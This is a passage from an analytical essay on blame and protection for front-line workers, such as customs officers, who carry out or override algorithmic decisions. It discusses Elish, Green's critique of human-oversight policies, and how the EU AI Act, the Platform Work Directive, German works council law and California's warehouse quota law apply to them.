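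So the operator doesn't always take the blame. Whether they do seems to depend partly on whether anyone has established the facts before people start looking for someone to blame. The German investigators of the Überlingen collision also looked beyond the crew and the controller, and named contradictory rules as a systemic cause. A customs office can prepare by recording how much time the schedule allowed, what the officer could see of the score, and whether she had asked for more time. It is easier to record these facts on the day than to reconstruct them after a scandal.

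Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her article can't show how often people blame the wrong person. It covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way, and notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall.

The bigger objection in customs is that some officers do deserve blame. Belgian officers saw their own lack of choice as protection against drug gangs, and nobody would trust officers with waivers if they never had to answer for them. But this supports matching blame to the amount of control an officer had. An officer who lied about what she saw had full control over the lie but very little over a schedule that gave her 60 minutes.

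### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will check its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies that call for such checks and argues that they have two flaws.

Policies that require people to oversee algorithms have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often can't tell which is which. The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but everybody believes it does, an agency can use it to justify an algorithm it should never have adopted. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake, which makes Elish's crumple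 zone part of official policy.

Green would put the main burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Much of the evidence from front-line work supports him. The Allegheny hotline staff followed more than half of the mandatory labels that faulty scores had produced, and most of the American bail judges made things worse when they overrode the algorithm. Workload makes oversight harder still. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, according to a university news item (Hindi, 2025).

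The same evidence also supports the best reply to him. The hotline staff did catch many of the errors. No public hearing before the launch could have found a database fault that appeared afterwards, and legislators aren't there to see chipped tiles through an open container door. Institutions overseeing a system can decide whether it should exist and what its goals should be, but somebody still has to deal with the individual order that is wrong.

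Green's proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to front-line challenges than as a replacement for them. His demand for evidence is particularly useful. Before a customs administration tells the public that officers check the software, it should know how many wrong orders they catch in the time they have. It could find out by planting a few known errors in the orders and counting how many the officers report, much as airports add fake weapons to X-ray images.

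An administration that accepts Green's evidence about human error might conclude that officers should have no power to override automated orders. But the officers would still be beside the container when something went wrong, and would probably still get the blame.

### The EU's AI Act and customs

European lawmakers have done more to protect importers whose goods are held and couriers whose app assigns their jobs than to protect officers who have to carry out automated orders on other people's goods.

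The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its main duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

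These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

The system that ranks containers will probably fall outside them even then. Annex III covers some uses of AI in law enforcement and border control, but these mostly involve assessing people, for example whether a traveller is a security risk, while a cargo score ranks consignments. Recital 59, part of the Act's introduction, adds that systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A recital only guides interpretation, and a tool that customs investigators used to judge whether a particular person was likely to offend could still be high-risk. But an ordinary check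 for undervalued tiles looks safely outside the high-risk category. If analysts write all the rules and set all the points by hand, the software may not even meet the Act's definition of AI.

Annex III does cover AI systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A system that gave the hardest inspections to the fastest officers, or graded officers by their waivers, could therefore be high-risk, which would give the officer some protection from being badly managed. The system that chose the containers was not high-risk, so the officer would have no protection from being sent to the wrong one.

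Even where the EU AI Act applies, it does little to protect a front-line officer who challenges an order. The organisation chooses who oversees the system, and it could choose an analyst in the capital instead of the front-line officer. Articles 14 and 26 don't forbid an employer from punishing an overseer for reversing an output. The Act does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but an officer who thinks that one order is mistaken isn't reporting a breach.

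The EU's data protection law already limits decisions that software makes alone. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, she can generally give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. This right belongs to individuals, not companies, so it does little for most importers. It doesn't help the officer at all.

### A directive that protects people who override

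The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, goes further. It covers companies, such as food delivery and taxi platforms, that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. She can also ask for a review, and the platform must send a written reply that gives reasons within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close her account. These rights come too late to fix a wrong route or an impossible delivery time, but they matter a great deal to a courier who has just lost her income.

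The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee their automated systems the authority to override decisions. Unlike the AI Act, it protects these staff from being dismissed, disciplined or treated badly for doing this job. An overseer can therefore restore a courier's account without fearing that she will be dismissed for the number of decisions she overrides.

Couriers don't get the same protection when they depart from an order. If a courier ignores a route because the road is flooded, she can contest a penalty afterwards, but the directive gives her no right to choose another route. Customs administrations, hospitals and ordinary warehouses aren't platforms, so the directive gives their staff no protection.

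Dencik and colleagues object that EU rules of this kind concentrate on data collection and model design, often with little regard for working conditions. The clause on overseers is partly an exception, since it covers what an employer may do to a person. But it doesn't cover work targets, so a platform could obey it and still give each overseer 200 cases a day.

### Works councils, safety law and warehouse quotas

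Workers in Germany have a stronger position before software is installed. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technical equipment to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the employer can't argue that the council doesn't need one.

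A log of overrides that names workers would normally fall under this rule. The council could agree to the log on condition that managers use it to correct the software and never to rank individuals. But the rule covers monitoring and gives the council no general say over whether the orders are right. It also applies only where staff have elected a council. Customs officers fall outside this Act and have staff councils under separate public-service laws.

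Such negotiations can change more if they start early. In *Between control and participation*, a case study of algorithmic management in logistics, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling distinguish the phases in which an organisation sets its goals, produces the data and analyses them. Once a company has set a goal of more parcels per hour, a council can still bargain over who sees the numbers, but the goal itself will be much harder to change.

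The clearest protection for workers who refuse comes from an older law, the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work. It forbids employers to penalise workers who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also protects a worker who can't reach her superior and takes appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to herself or others, unless she acts carelessly. The warehouse worker who won't go under a leaning rack has a good claim to this protection. A European nurse in Adam Hart's position might have one too, though with a doctor within earshot she would have to ask first. The directive doesn't protect an officer who merely thinks an inspection is pointless.

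Some American states regulate warehouse targets directly. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the possible consequences of missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules, and employers may not punish workers for missing a quota that does. Workers can ask for their own speed data. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. New York has a similar law.

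These laws can free up some of the time a worker needs to notice an error. They don't give her a right to dispute the software's choice of item or shelf, and they don't apply to customs officers or nurses.

| Law | Whom it mainly protects | What it gives a worker who carries out a decision on others |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People affected by high-risk systems, including workers | Authority and training if she is the chosen overseer, but no specific protection when she overrides |
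| EU data protection law | The person affected by a fully automated decision | Nothing |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Protection from punishment if she oversees a platform's systems |
| German Works Constitution Act | Workers whom software can monitor | A collective say over override logs |
| EU safety directive | Workers in danger | Protection when she acts against a serious and imminent danger |
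| California's warehouse quota law | Warehouse workers with quotas | Nothing outside warehouses |

Almost none of these protections apply to the Belgian officer in the floor tiles case. The container score probably isn't high-risk, her employer isn't a platform and nobody is in danger. The new EU customs code lets her administration depart from a recommendation but doesn't give her that freedom. Her protection depends on national employment law and any procedure her administration has written.

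The administration could improve that procedure without new legislation by borrowing the clause from the Platform Work Directive. It could promise not to discipline an officer for a waiver that she recorded truthfully and her supervisor approved, even if the container turns out to be irregular. In the hypothetical office, seven of 252 careful waivers were wrong, so a rule that punished every wrong waiver would mostly punish officers who had used good judgement.

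The promise would not cover an officer who lied about what she had seen. A bribed officer might be harder to catch, because she could truthfully write that the cartons were marked "factory seconds" while knowing that a smuggler had printed those words. But if random checks kept finding irregular loads among those one officer had waived, the administration could withdraw her power to waive without proving that she took money.
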